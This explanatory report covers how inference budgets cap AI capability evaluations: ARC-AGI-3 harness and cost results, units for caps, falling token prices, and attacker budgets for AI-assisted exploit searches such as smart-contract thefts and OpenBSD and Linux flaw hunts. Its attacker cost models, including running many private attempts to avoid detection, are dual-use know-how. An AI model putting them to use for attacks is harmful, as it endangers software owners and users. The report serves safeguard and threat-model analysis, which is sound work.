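In September 2026 the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses (the scaffolding described earlier). According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on earlier work. The foundation published the score and total cost at several levels of reasoning effort,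 which sets how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

With both harnesses, the cost rises as the effort falls. A model that thinks less per move makes more moves, and the extra moves cost more than the reduced thinking saves. With the Standard harness, a tester who chose medium effort to save money would have paid 84% more than at maximum effort and reported a score 24 points lower. Plotted against cost, the scores slope downward. This plot isn't a capability curve as defined earlier, because each point comes from a different setting and no run was simply given more money. But it could easily mislead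 someone who assumed that the most expensive run showed the model at its best.

The harness made a larger difference than the reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its best score with the Standard harness. Across the combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter.

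OpenAI had published the cause about five weeks earlier, after tests with an older model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again each time. When the reasoning was kept and the record was condensed instead of cut, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in reporting the higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the same conclusion.

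The foundation had good reason to use its Standard harness, which puts every company's model in the same conditions for comparison. TNW points out that the widely repeated jump from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.9% for Astra mixed the two harnesses, and that Astra's like-for-like score was 62.7%. A claim about the model's ceiling should instead use the adapter's score, because the adapter relies on documented features that any paying developer can use. A user who wanted the games solved would choose it, get a far better result and pay about $7,000 less. A tester with only the Standard harness could have spent $48,090 and still underestimated the model by 60 points.

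According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet considers it fair to use general settings that are available to all customers and were not built for the test, as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported.

### The limit in December 2026

ARC Prize announced its 2026 results on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapter and 70.3% with the Standard harness. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the Standard harness, at 81.2%. ARC Prize's summary list, *Results*, gives one score per model for each test and no costs. It lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, behind GPT-6.2. Which of the two models looks more capable therefore depends on the harness. On the original ARC-AGI-1 tasks, several models now score 98.5%.

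ARC Prize's current testing policy still caps every run on the semi-private set at $10,000 and lists no exceptions. The policy refers to the Astra results, so it must have been updated after them. The notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* also say that the chart includes only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. Yet all eight Astra runs in the table above were on the semi-private set, and the cheapest cost $17,332. Had the foundation enforced the limit, it would have stopped even the cheapest run with 42% of the money unspent, and there would be no complete score for the model that did best on the test that September.

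In 2024 the limit kept the 87.5% run off the leaderboard. By late 2026 it no longer seems to restrict the largest commercial models, but readers can still rely on the cost that the foundation prints next to each score.

The prize competition doesn't use token prices. Entrants submit programs that run offline on fixed hardware for a fixed time, so no company can change the limits by revising its prices. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard using four L4 graphics processors for twelve hours. To fit a model with 176 billion parameters onto that hardware, Frieder removed parts of it and stored much of the rest at three bits per number. The winning score on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks was 91.25%, up from the 24.03% that *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) records for the year before. The limits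 don't cover work done before the run, which in Frieder's case included training the model further with reinforcement learning.

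## Dollars, tokens or computation: the unit in which a cap is stated

ARC Prize limits its leaderboard runs in dollars and its competition entries in hours on fixed hardware, while OpenAI set the budgets for o3-preview in samples per task. A tester can convert between these units, but each conversion depends on a fact about the model, the seller or the machine. Several of those facts change from month to month, so the choice of unit affects how long a claim stays true.

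### What each unit counts

| Unit | What it counts | What a tester needs to convert it into tokens |
|---|---|---|
| List-price dollars | Tokens of each type, multiplied by the seller's posted price for that type | The price list and the mix of token types |
| Provider's own cost | What the company running the model spends on hardware and power | Its costs and the speed of its machines, which are seldom public |
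| Tokens | Text the model reads and writes, including hidden reasoning | Nothing, if the tester says which types count |
| Arithmetic operations | Multiplications and additions that the chips perform | How much of the model each token uses |
| GPU-hours | Number of graphics processors, multiplied by hours of use | Tokens per second at a given load |
| Attempts | Separate tries at the task | A token limit for each try |
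| Elapsed time | Hours on the clock from start to finish | The speed of the model and its tools |

When an agent sends the same record again at every step, the provider can store the results of processing it and reuse them, which makes the repeated part cached input. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, describes this reuse as extremely high in agent workloads. Cached tokens take little new computation but count towards a token cap like any others.

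Input tokens also cost less than output tokens. *AI inference pricing is more volatile than most people realize*, a forum post by the makers of a weekly price index, reports that output tokens cost 3.74 times as much on average, and that caching cuts the price of input tokens by 66%, though only about one product in five offers it. The agent from the first section reads a 50,000-token record at each of twenty steps. If it writes 500 tokens each time and input costs $1 per million tokens, its 1.01 million tokens cost $1.04 without caching and $0.41 with it. A model that wrote all 1.01 million tokens would cost $3.78, so the price of the same token cap can vary ninefold.

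Testers don't always make clear whether a cap counts all tokens or only output tokens. McFadyen and colleagues describe the usual limit on Humanity's Last Exam as 64,000 total tokens in one place and 64,000 output tokens in another. For a short question answered without tools, the two are nearly the same. The agent above would take 128 steps to produce 64,000 output tokens and would use about 6.4 million tokens in total.

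McFadyen and colleagues converted limits in turns or hours into tokens by checking how many tokens their own runs had used by the time the published limit would have stopped them. The limit of 250 turns on SWE-Bench Pro came to about 16 million tokens, and the limit of 3.3 hours on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, came to about 7.3 million. A faster model would have used more tokens in the same 3.3 hours.

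### Operations and machine time

By a common approximation, a model performs two arithmetic operations per token for every parameter (a number set in training) it uses. This leaves out some work that grows with the length of the text. Many models use only some of their parameters for any one token. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) cites a DeepSeek model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion. Running it for 57 million tokens, the amount o3-preview used per task in its larger run, would take about 4 × 10^18 operations. A model that used all 671 billion parameters would need 18 times as many. Developers of closed models rarely publish parameter counts, so an outside tester usually can't do the calculation.

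Machine time is an even looser measure, because it depends on how many requests the system handles at once. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 system from MLCommons, an industry body that benchmarks AI hardware. With 1,536 requests running at once, the system produced about 48,900 tokens per second, or 32 for each user. With only five, the same class of machine produced 804 per second, or 161 for each user. Generating 57 million output tokens would take 19 minutes of machine time at the first rate and almost 20 hours at the second.

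Chips also differ in how much of their arithmetic they can put to use. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) therefore adds memory and communication between chips to the usual count of operations per second. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. Such differences in usable arithmetic do not affect a cap on the operations that a model actually performs. But a cap on what an attacker's chips could perform at full speed would loosen as chips improved, because the same nominal arithmetic would produce more tokens.

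### What a list price includes

The list price includes the seller's margin, which can be large or negative. Du reports that OpenAI's o1 cost $15 per million input tokens, while DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, cost $0.55. These prices alone don't show how much of the gap was margin, because DeepSeek may have been selling at a loss and the two models may need very different amounts of computation per token. Du attributes the higher price to market power, arguing that nobody could profitably sell reasoning for $0.55 if it were inherently expensive, but this assumes that DeepSeek was making a profit. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) describes providers with spare capacity selling below marginal cost to win customers, and an attacker who buys from one of them pays less than the provider spends on the computation.

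Many customers may also pay less than the list price. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, mentions caching, batch processing, committed use and enterprise agreements as sources of discounts that the public record doesn't show. One model in Zhu's data had three prices at release, depending on whether the customer bought from the developer, which offered a launch discount, or from other sellers. For a ceiling claim, the tester should use the lowest price the attacker could realistically get, because the same budget buys more tokens at a lower price.

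### The case for dollars

Attackers have budgets in money, which they can split between tokens and other resources. A token cap would not count the $36 of processor time that improved a hacking agent in the Princeton study, but a dollar cap could easily include it.

Dollars also allow comparisons between models that need different numbers of tokens for the same result. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a summary of work by the research group Epoch AI, compares two OpenAI models on university-level mathematics problems. o4-mini scored about 27% using 43 million output tokens at high reasoning effort. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 matched that score with 5 million tokens at low effort. Had each GPT-5.2 token cost 8.6 times as much, both results would have cost the same. A fixed conversion rate between old and new tokens would not work across tasks, because McFadyen and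 colleagues found that newer models solved tasks with fewer output tokens on four of six benchmarks, but found no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) recommends that evaluators publish the cost of their benchmark runs, because otherwise readers can't tell technical improvement from higher spending.

The most serious problem with a dollar cap is that the seller controls the price. A new price can change the verdict on a claim, as with o3-preview, even though nobody has learned anything about the model. A dollar cap at list price also doesn't describe people who never pay that price.

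### The case for computation

A cap stated in tokens or operations stays the same when prices change. A model given 50 million tokens should fail about as often in two years as it does today, if its tools stay the same. For a claim about a single model, tokens are usually more practical than operations because outsiders can count them.

A token cap also covers people who do not pay the list price. The developer pays what it costs to run the model, and someone who downloads a model's weights pays for hardware. Someone using a stolen account may pay nothing per token until the owner or the provider notices, so a dollar cap based on the list price does not limit them.

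Owning the hardware doesn't necessarily make tokens cheap, though. In the MLCommons results, the machine with five requests used about 61 times as much machine time per token as the busy one. A commercial provider keeps its machines busy with many customers' requests. An attacker making one long attempt on a private machine can't do that, and may pay more per token than the provider's customers do. Running many attempts in parallel would lower the cost per token, but that helps only if the task suits parallel attempts.

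For a model with published weights, the lowest price among the companies hosting it is a reasonable first estimate of an attacker's cost. Gundlach and colleagues expect little markup on such models because anyone can host them. According to the forum post, these models are priced 81% below closed models on equivalent platforms. List prices are a weaker guide to what a closed model's developer spends to run it, since those costs are private, and weakest for the costs of someone who has stolen the model.

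The drawback of a token cap is that readers can't tell from it who could afford that much inference, as the o3-preview case also showed. At the 20 cents per million tokens in AISI's cheapest case, 57 million tokens would cost about $11 instead of thousands of dollars. Anyone deciding whether a model needs safeguards therefore has to convert the cap into money, and if the tester doesn't do this, different readers will probably use different prices.

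### How long a dollar-capped claim lasts

Suppose a task needs B million tokens and the price is p dollars per million, so that success costs Bp today. The tester claims that nobody spending up to D dollars can do it, which is true as long as Bp is greater than D. If prices fall k-fold every year, the cost after t years is Bp / k^t. The claim expires when this cost has fallen to D, which gives

t = log(Bp / D) / log(k)

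At $80 per million, 57 million tokens cost $4,560 (Bp), which is 45.6 times a cap of $100 (D). If prices fall tenfold a year, the claim holds for log(45.6) / log(10), or about 1.7 years, until the tokens cost only $100. An attacker with twice the money could afford them about three and a half months sooner.

B can fall too. When OpenAI changed two settings in the ARC-AGI-3 test, the same model needed a sixth as many output tokens. A similar saving here would reduce the cost to $760 and shorten the life of the claim to about 0.9 years, even if the model did not improve.

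The tester often doesn't know B, because the model hasn't succeeded at any budget. The formula still gives a minimum life for the claim. If the model failed with a cap of C million tokens, the claim should last at least log(Cp / D) / log(k) years, provided that the attacker's tools are no better than the tester's. The same formula gives the size of the buffer that the second section left open, since a claim meant to last T years needs a test at k^T times the attacker's budget. If prices fall threefold a year, a two-year claim needs a ninefold buffer, and if they fall tenfold a year, it needs a hundredfold buffer.

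### How fast prices fall

Published estimates of how fast inference prices are falling differ widely, largely because they measure different things. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the token price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell only 5-fold to 10-fold between April 2024 and November 2025. They counted the cost of running a whole benchmark, so a model with cheap tokens but very long answers no longer appeared cheap. They attribute about threefold a year to better algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data and model designs, and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition.

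The most recent estimate shows prices falling slightly faster than theirs does. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, puts the fall at about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, explain that the estimate tracks the cheapest way to reach a given score at each point in time. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, repeats an example from the study: scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science, cost about $0.30 per question in January 2025 and $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna in mid-2026.

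But GPT-5.6 Luna is a different model, so its low price doesn't affect a claim about the older one, just as GPT-5.2 Pro's price didn't affect claims about o3-preview. For a claim about one model, k has to be the rate at which that model becomes cheaper to run.

Zhu measures both rates from 21,024 posted prices. An index that followed each model's own price fell by 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. An index that adjusted for capability fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. The whole difference came from more capable models entering the market at prices close to those of the models they surpassed. Of the 203 models that Zhu could follow from July to August 2026, 72% kept the same price.

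The adjusted fall is much slower than Roodman's, partly because Zhu's index covers tokens across the whole market and not only the cheapest way to reach a given score. The adjusted fall also stopped during the first seven months of 2026. Zhu found no clear fall in the price per completed task, but those data included only 14 of the 87 models on Roodman's cost frontier, so they can't be used to test Roodman's result.

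Some prices fell steeply, even though the average fall was 7%. In Epoch AI's tables, the price of GPT-3 dropped from $60 to $20 per million tokens between November 2021 and September 2022. The price of Llama 2-7B, a model with published weights, dropped from $0.20 to $0.13 in four and a half months. These drops are equivalent to annual falls of about 4-fold and 3-fold.

| What becomes cheaper | Source | Fall per year | Life of the $100 claim |
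|---|---|---|---|
| A given benchmark score, with any model | Roodman | 13-fold | 1.5 years |
| A given benchmark score, with any model | Gundlach and colleagues | 5-fold to 10-fold | 1.7 to 2.4 years |
| Tokens, adjusted for capability | Zhu | 1.7-fold | 7.5 years |
| The same model, two steep cuts | Epoch AI | About 3-fold to 4-fold | 2.7 to 3.3 years |
| The same model, average | Zhu | 1.07-fold | 55 years |

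Only the last two rows apply to a claim about a single model. The 55-year figure isn't credible, because it extrapolates 19 months of list prices over half a century, and few companies will keep selling a model for that long. For a claim meant to last a year or two, a threefold price cut each year seems a sensible cautious assumption. It is well above the average but close to the cuts some models have had. For published weights, the tester also has to allow for better chips and software, which lower the cost of running the model whatever its developer charges.

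Du finds almost no steady decline in the prices of flagship models, and an exponential curve explains only 3% of the variation in them. But this can't show that a particular expensive model will stay expensive, because Du defines a flagship as a model costing more than $5 per million input tokens, so any model whose price fell below that would leave the group.

Some costs have risen. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that running frontier models became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. Epoch AI argues that many of the harder tasks models have recently learned to do inherently take more steps, so each attempt is expensive to run. An attacker who always wants the newest model may therefore face growing bills. Token prices could also rise if providers stop selling below cost. In that case k would be less than 1, and price changes would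 not cause a claim that is true today to expire.

### Limits that money does not lift

An attacker with plenty of money may still run out of time. At 161 tokens per second, the faster speed per user in the MLCommons results, a model can write about 14 million output tokens in 24 hours. At 32 per second, it can write fewer than 3 million. An attacker who must succeed within a day can pay for more attempts in parallel, but can't fit more tokens into a single attempt without a faster service. EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026), which describes a new hardware benchmark, reports that the cheapest chip is rarely the fastest. A tester who converts dollars into tokens at the lowest price may therefore be assuming a service that is too slow for an attacker with a deadline.

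Rate limits work similarly. An account limited to 1 million tokens per hour needs 57 hours to use 57 million, whatever its owner is willing to pay. An attacker with several accounts could run attempts in parallel, and could also continue one long attempt across accounts if they can transfer the record of the work between them.

Account bans are harder to treat as part of a cap. Suppose a provider usually detects an attack within 5 million tokens, and a tester stops the evaluation there. The ceiling claim is supposed to help decide whether the model needs safeguards such as bans, so the tester would be using a safeguard as evidence that the model needs none. The claim would also fail if someone stole the weights or the provider's monitoring got worse. It is better to test the model without the ban and argue separately about how well the provider detects misuse.

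A deadline set by the task itself, such as a nightly password change, doesn't have this problem. The tester should still state it separately from the token cap, because faster chips can process more tokens in the same night.

### A dated cap in both units

A cap that readers can check later needs the token counts, the prices on the day of the test, and the assumptions that connect them to an attacker. Here is an invented example for an agent that reuses most of its context:

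| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and date | Model M, a named version, tested on 1 December 2026 |
| Tokens per attempt | 100 million: 90 million cached input, 8 million new input, 2 million output |
| Attempts | 5 per task, with no information passed between them |
| Price per million | $0.50 cached, $5 new input, $25 output, at the developer's list price |
| Cost per attempt | $45 + $40 + $50 = $135 |
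| Operations | Supplied by the developer, if it will disclose them |
| Time | Up to 12 hours per attempt, with no rate limit or ban |
| Attacker covered | Anyone spending up to $15 per attempt |
| Assumed price fall | Threefold a year for this model |
| Review date | 1 December 2028 |

The tested budget is nine times what the attacker can afford, so the margin lasts two years if token prices fall threefold each year. The tester should review the claim sooner if the same mix of tokens becomes available for $15, whether through a price cut, a discount or a cheaper host. The dollar figures don't apply to someone with a stolen account, but the test still covers attempts of up to 100 million tokens. Better tools would also be a reason to review the claim, even if prices hadn't changed.

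## Who might spend the money, and how much they would pay

The example record in the previous section covered anyone who spends up to $15 per attempt, a figure chosen only to make the arithmetic easy. A real tester has to justify the figure by deciding who the attacker is, what a success is worth to them, and how they would divide their money between attempts.

### What an attacker could spend and what they would spend

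Suppose a criminal group has $1 million to spend in a year. It earns about $20,000 from each company it breaks into, so it has no reason to spend more than that on any one company. It makes up to 100 attempts at each company, at $200 each, and attacks 50 companies a year.

| Way of setting the cap | Dollars | Tokens at $1.20 per million |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the group could put into one attempt | $1,000,000 | 833 billion |
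| The most it would spend on one company | $20,000 | 16.7 billion |
| What it would spend on one attempt | $200 | 167 million |

All three rows describe the same group, but the largest cap is 5,000 times the smallest. On the example curve from the second section, the model succeeds in 39% of attempts at $200 and, by a very rough extrapolation, 75% at $20,000. With a threshold of 40%, the developer would add safeguards at $20,000 but not at $200.

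For this group, the tester should cap each attempt at $200 and make 100 attempts at each task, because the group would spend its $20,000 that way. A single $20,000 attempt would show what the model can do in one very long run, which this group would never pay for.

### How cryptographers sorted attackers by budget

Cryptographers faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when they had to decide how long encryption keys should be. An attacker with no better method can try every possible key, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys. In *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996) listed attackers by budget and calculated how quickly each could find a key. The table gives each attacker's fastest option for a 56-bit key, the length used by the US Data Encryption Standard (DES).

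| Attacker | Budget | Average time to find a 56-bit key | Cost per key | Key length needed in late 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker with borrowed computer time | Tiny | Infeasible | None given | 45 bits |
| Hacker with one programmable chip | $400 | 38 years | $5,000 | 50 bits |
| Small business | $10,000 | 556 days | $5,000 | 55 bits |
| Corporate department | $300,000 | 3 hours | $38 | 60 bits |
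| Big company | $10 million | 6 minutes | $38 | 70 bits |
| Intelligence agency | $300 million | 12 seconds | $38 | 75 bits |

The three richest attackers pay the same $38 per key, although their budgets differ a thousandfold. They all use custom chips, and a larger budget buys more chips, which find more keys per day. The hacker can't get this price because custom chips require a large investment before they find the first key. Someone who attacks with an AI model mostly avoids this barrier by buying tokens from a provider one attempt at a time, so people with little capital can also achieve a low cost per success.

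Blaze and colleagues also distinguished what the agency could do from what it would do. With $300 million it could find 75-bit keys, but only about five a year at $19 million each, and few victims would be worth that. They thought spending $300 million would be hard to justify for a single target but entirely reasonable for a cipher used around the world. Similarly, a flaw in one company's website is worth what that company has to lose, while a flaw in a common operating system may be worth something at every site that runs it.

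For data that must stay secret for 20 years, they added about 14 bits, assuming that computing power at a given price doubles every 18 months. Adding 14 bits multiplies the attacker's work by 16,384. This is the same kind of buffer as k^T in the previous section, but it covers a much longer period than most ceiling claims need to last.

The cryptographers' final recommendation that everyone use 90-bit keys is harder to apply to inference budgets. Strong encryption costs hardly more than weak encryption, so it made sense to protect all data against the richest attacker. A tester pays for every token and can't match an intelligence agency's budget by default. Trying every key is also certain to succeed eventually, so the cryptographers could calculate what any budget would achieve without spending it. Nobody can calculate a model's chance of finding an exploit this way.

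### RAND's levels of attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organization RAND, sorts attackers for a different purpose, which is to help developers protect their models from theft. It defines five levels of "operational capacity" based on money, people, time and existing infrastructure. The second level is roughly one capable person working for several weeks with up to $10,000. The third is ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to $1 million, and it covers many well-known criminal groups. The fifth is about 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions.

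Each budget is for one specific operation, so it is closer to a spending cap per target than to a cap per attempt or to the group's total wealth. It also has to cover more than inference. If a criminal team at the third level spent a tenth of its $1 million budget on tokens, it could buy about 83 billion at $1.20 per million.

The levels assume that skill and money grow together, but AI models weaken that link. Anthropic writes that the cost, effort and expertise needed to find and exploit software flaws have all fallen dramatically. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way to run code on a remote machine, and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. Somebody at the second level might therefore spend nearly all of their $10,000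 on tokens, enough for 83 attempts of 100 million tokens each.

RAND estimates how feasible each attack method is for a single operation and warns that the chance of at least one success rises when many groups try. If an attack works 2% of the time and 50 groups each try it once, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%, assuming the attempts are independent.

### The break-even rule

For an attacker who wants money, the value of the prize puts a limit on spending. Let V be what a success is worth after other costs, such as laundering the proceeds. Let c be the cost of an attempt and p its chance of success. One more attempt brings in pV on average and costs c, so it is worth making as long as pV is greater than c, or

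c / p < V

The left side is the cost per success from the second section. Since p cannot exceed 1, the attacker never has reason to pay more than V for a single attempt.

If the attacker knows p, past failures don't change the expected cost of a success. With a 1% chance at $200 per attempt, it is $20,000 both before the first attempt and after 500 failures. But attackers rarely know p, and every failure is evidence that it is low. Suppose an attacker initially treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n failures, the estimated chance of success on the next attempt is 1 / (n + 2), by Laplace's rule of succession. The attacker then continues while c(n + 2) is less than V.

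If each attempt costs $200 and the prize is worth $20,000, this attacker gives up after 98 failures, having spent $19,600. An attacker who starts with a lower estimate of p stops sooner. The value of the prize is therefore a reasonable cap on spending per target, which is why the criminal group above would spend up to $20,000 on one company.

An attacker who gets only one attempt must decide how long to let it run. On the example curve, each doubling of the budget adds about 5.4 percentage points to the chance of success, which is worth about $5,400 when the prize is $100,000. Doubling the budget from $5,400 to $10,800 therefore breaks even, and the next doubling loses money. If the curve stayed straight that far, a gang with one chance at $100,000 would spend between 5% and 11% of the prize. That is at least 90 times the cost of the most expensive run in the AISI test that inspired the curve.

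### Break-even in practice: smart contracts

Xiao, Killian and colleagues made this calculation with real models in a December 2025 study for Anthropic. They chose smart contracts, programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. Anyone can read a contract's code and see how much money it controls, so V is unusually easy to measure. They selected 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws and at least $1,000 available for trading. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5 once on each contract, for up to an hour, in a simulated copy of the blockchain.

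| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt, c | $3,476 / 2,849 | $1.22 |
| Chance of success, p | 2 / 2,849 | 0.07% |
| Cost per success, c / p | $3,476 / 2 | $1,738 |
| Value of a success, V | $3,694 / 2 | $1,847 |
| Profit per success | $1,847 − $1,738 | $109 |

The search barely passes the break-even rule, so an attacker should keep going. That result depends on two successes, and the search would have lost money if GPT-5 had missed either flaw. With two observed successes, the 95% interval for the average count runs from about 0.24 to 7.2, which puts the true cost per success between about $480 and $14,400. The team's October 2025 search shows that a profit was possible then, but not that a second search of the same size would have made one.

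Xiao and colleagues call their cost a rough upper bound, because they spent most of the money on contracts in which the model found nothing. A thief could first discard unpromising contracts by looking at patterns in the code and at when each contract appeared. But a thief also has competitors. Four days after the models found one of the flaws, a real attacker exploited it and took about $1,000. An anonymous white-hat hacker rescued the money at risk from the other flaw. Exploiting that second flaw in June would have brought in nearly $19,000, because more money was available then.

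A tester who knew only that each attempt cost $1.22 could badly misjudge this attacker. Each run had a 0.07% chance of finding an exploitable contract, so a test of 100 contracts would find one only about 7% of the time. The number of attempts matters much more here than the budget for each, because the attacker's advantage came from running the model 2,849 times.

The size of the prize matters even more. At the same 0.07% chance, a contract from which a thief could take $1 million would justify attempts costing up to about $700 each. In November 2025 an attacker took far more than that, over $120 million, from Balancer, a cryptocurrency trading application. Valuable contracts are not noticeably harder to attack either, because the researchers found almost no correlation between the complexity of a contract's code and the amount stolen. In their separate test on contracts that real attackers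 had robbed, two of the 19 flaws that models exploited accounted for 92% of the money. The average prize is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker would pay to reach the largest ones.

V can also depend on the model. On one contract in that test, GPT-5 took $1.12 million in simulated funds, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million by using the same flaw against many more pools of money. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, repeated the test in May 2026 on 12 newer cases. Claude Mythos Preview took $35 million, with up to eight tries at each contract. The total taken by Anthropic's best models had been doubling every 0.7 months.

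The 12 contracts were all known to be vulnerable, so these figures can't show whether searching for new targets would be profitable. But they average almost $3 million per contract. At that value, a one-in-a-thousand chance of success would justify spending $2,900 on an attempt, more than 2,000 times what the first study spent on each. A tester who bases a cap on one model's takings should recalculate it for the next model.

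### What searches for software flaws have cost

Most software doesn't hold money, so researchers usually report what a search cost but can't say what the result was worth. Carlini and colleagues give several such costs for Claude Mythos Preview.

| Task | Total cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Search OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security | Under $20,000 for 1,000 runs | A 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash machines remotely, and several dozen other findings |
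| Search FFmpeg, a widely used video library | About $10,000 for several hundred runs | A 16-year-old flaw and several more important ones |
| Turn a known Linux flaw into an exploit | Under $1,000, half a day | Full control for an ordinary user of the machine |
| Combine two known Linux flaws into an exploit | Under $2,000, less than a day | Full control for an ordinary user of the machine |

The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this number "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody could tell beforehand which of the thousand runs would succeed. An attacker with $50 would have had roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding that flaw. A tester would need 1,000 runs, each capped at about $50, to reproduce the search.

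An attacker who has to avoid detection could still make a thousand runs, because failed attempts on a private copy of the software alert nobody. The Anthropic team gave the model a copy in an isolated container, and an attacker can do the same. The risk of detection limits attempts to break into a live network, but not the earlier search for a way in.

In the same work, Mythos Preview scanned the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, several thousand times. It found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but it did not manage to exploit any of them from outside the machine. The team doesn't give the cost, but if each scan cost about $20, the average for OpenBSD, 3,000 scans would come to $60,000. That is more than someone at RAND's second level has for an operation, but far less than the $1 million available at the third. The failure is therefore fairly good evidence that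 a lone professional with the same tools would also fail, but much weaker evidence that a large criminal group would.

Defenders can raise these costs. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, quotes Drew Breunig's argument that defenders must spend more tokens on finding exploits than attackers will spend on using them. This is a useful warning, but the two sides' spending isn't directly comparable. Defenders have to find and fix every serious flaw because an attacker needs only one, but each fix protects against every attacker. For a tester, a success may cost much less on old, unpatched software than on a target whose owners have already searched it with a similar model.

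### What a state would pay

A state that wants another government's documents can't easily put a price on them, but it has other ways of getting them and shouldn't pay more for inference than the cheapest of those would cost. Its limit is therefore that cost or the value of the documents, whichever is lower.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the simulated network attack *The Last Ones* in three of ten attempts, with a cap of 100 million tokens each. The state could instead hire a human expert, who would need 20 hours and cost $2,000 at an assumed wage of $100 an hour. At a 30% success rate, the state should be willing to pay up to $600 per attempt, which would buy 500 million tokens at an assumed price of $1.20 per million. That is five times AISI's cap, and AISI expects the model to do better with more than 100 million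 tokens. Mythos Preview may well have cost more to run than the assumed token price.

An adversary could buy some exploits instead of using a model to develop them. RAND uses $500,000 as an example of what it might cost to buy or develop a remote code execution exploit for Chrome. A state without one could spend up to that much on inference before buying became cheaper. At $1.20 per million tokens, $500,000 would buy about 417 billion tokens.

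But a state that already has the tools might pay far less than this price. RAND explains that leading states build exploits and infrastructure once and use them many times, so another attack costs them much less than developing one from scratch. A state with an unused Chrome exploit in stock has little reason to pay for a model to find another.

The substitute can also be slower, and a state in a hurry may pay extra for speed. Expert testers told Carlini and colleagues that exploits Mythos Preview wrote in hours would have taken them weeks. Sometimes no substitute exists. People had overlooked the OpenBSD flaw for 27 years, so one more person hired to look might not have found it. Then only the value of the result limits spending, and states can value a single target very highly. Blaze and colleagues mention that the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship for salvaging one Russian submarine, cost more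 than $300 million.

The substitution rule therefore works best for routine operations, where staff and exploits have approximate market prices. For the highest-priority operations, total budgets are a better guide. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations. If a state spent $400 million on 100 operations, the average budget would be $4 million. The top of RAND's scale, $1 billion for one operation, is more than North Korea's entire cyber spending for a year. That budget is more realistic for the United States, whose Defense Department had at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020.

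### Businesses and AI developers

Some ceiling claims are about whether a model can replace skilled workers or carry out AI research on its own. Deployers, the people and companies that run a model for their own ends, would pay for that work, so they matter to these claims even if they have no criminal motive.

A business that uses a model for ordinary work follows the substitution rule too. If an employee can do a job for $2,000, the business has little reason to spend more than that on tokens for the same result, and it should spend less if somebody has to check the output. It may pay more if it needs the work done overnight. A cap near the price of human labor therefore suits a claim that a model can't economically replace people at a task.

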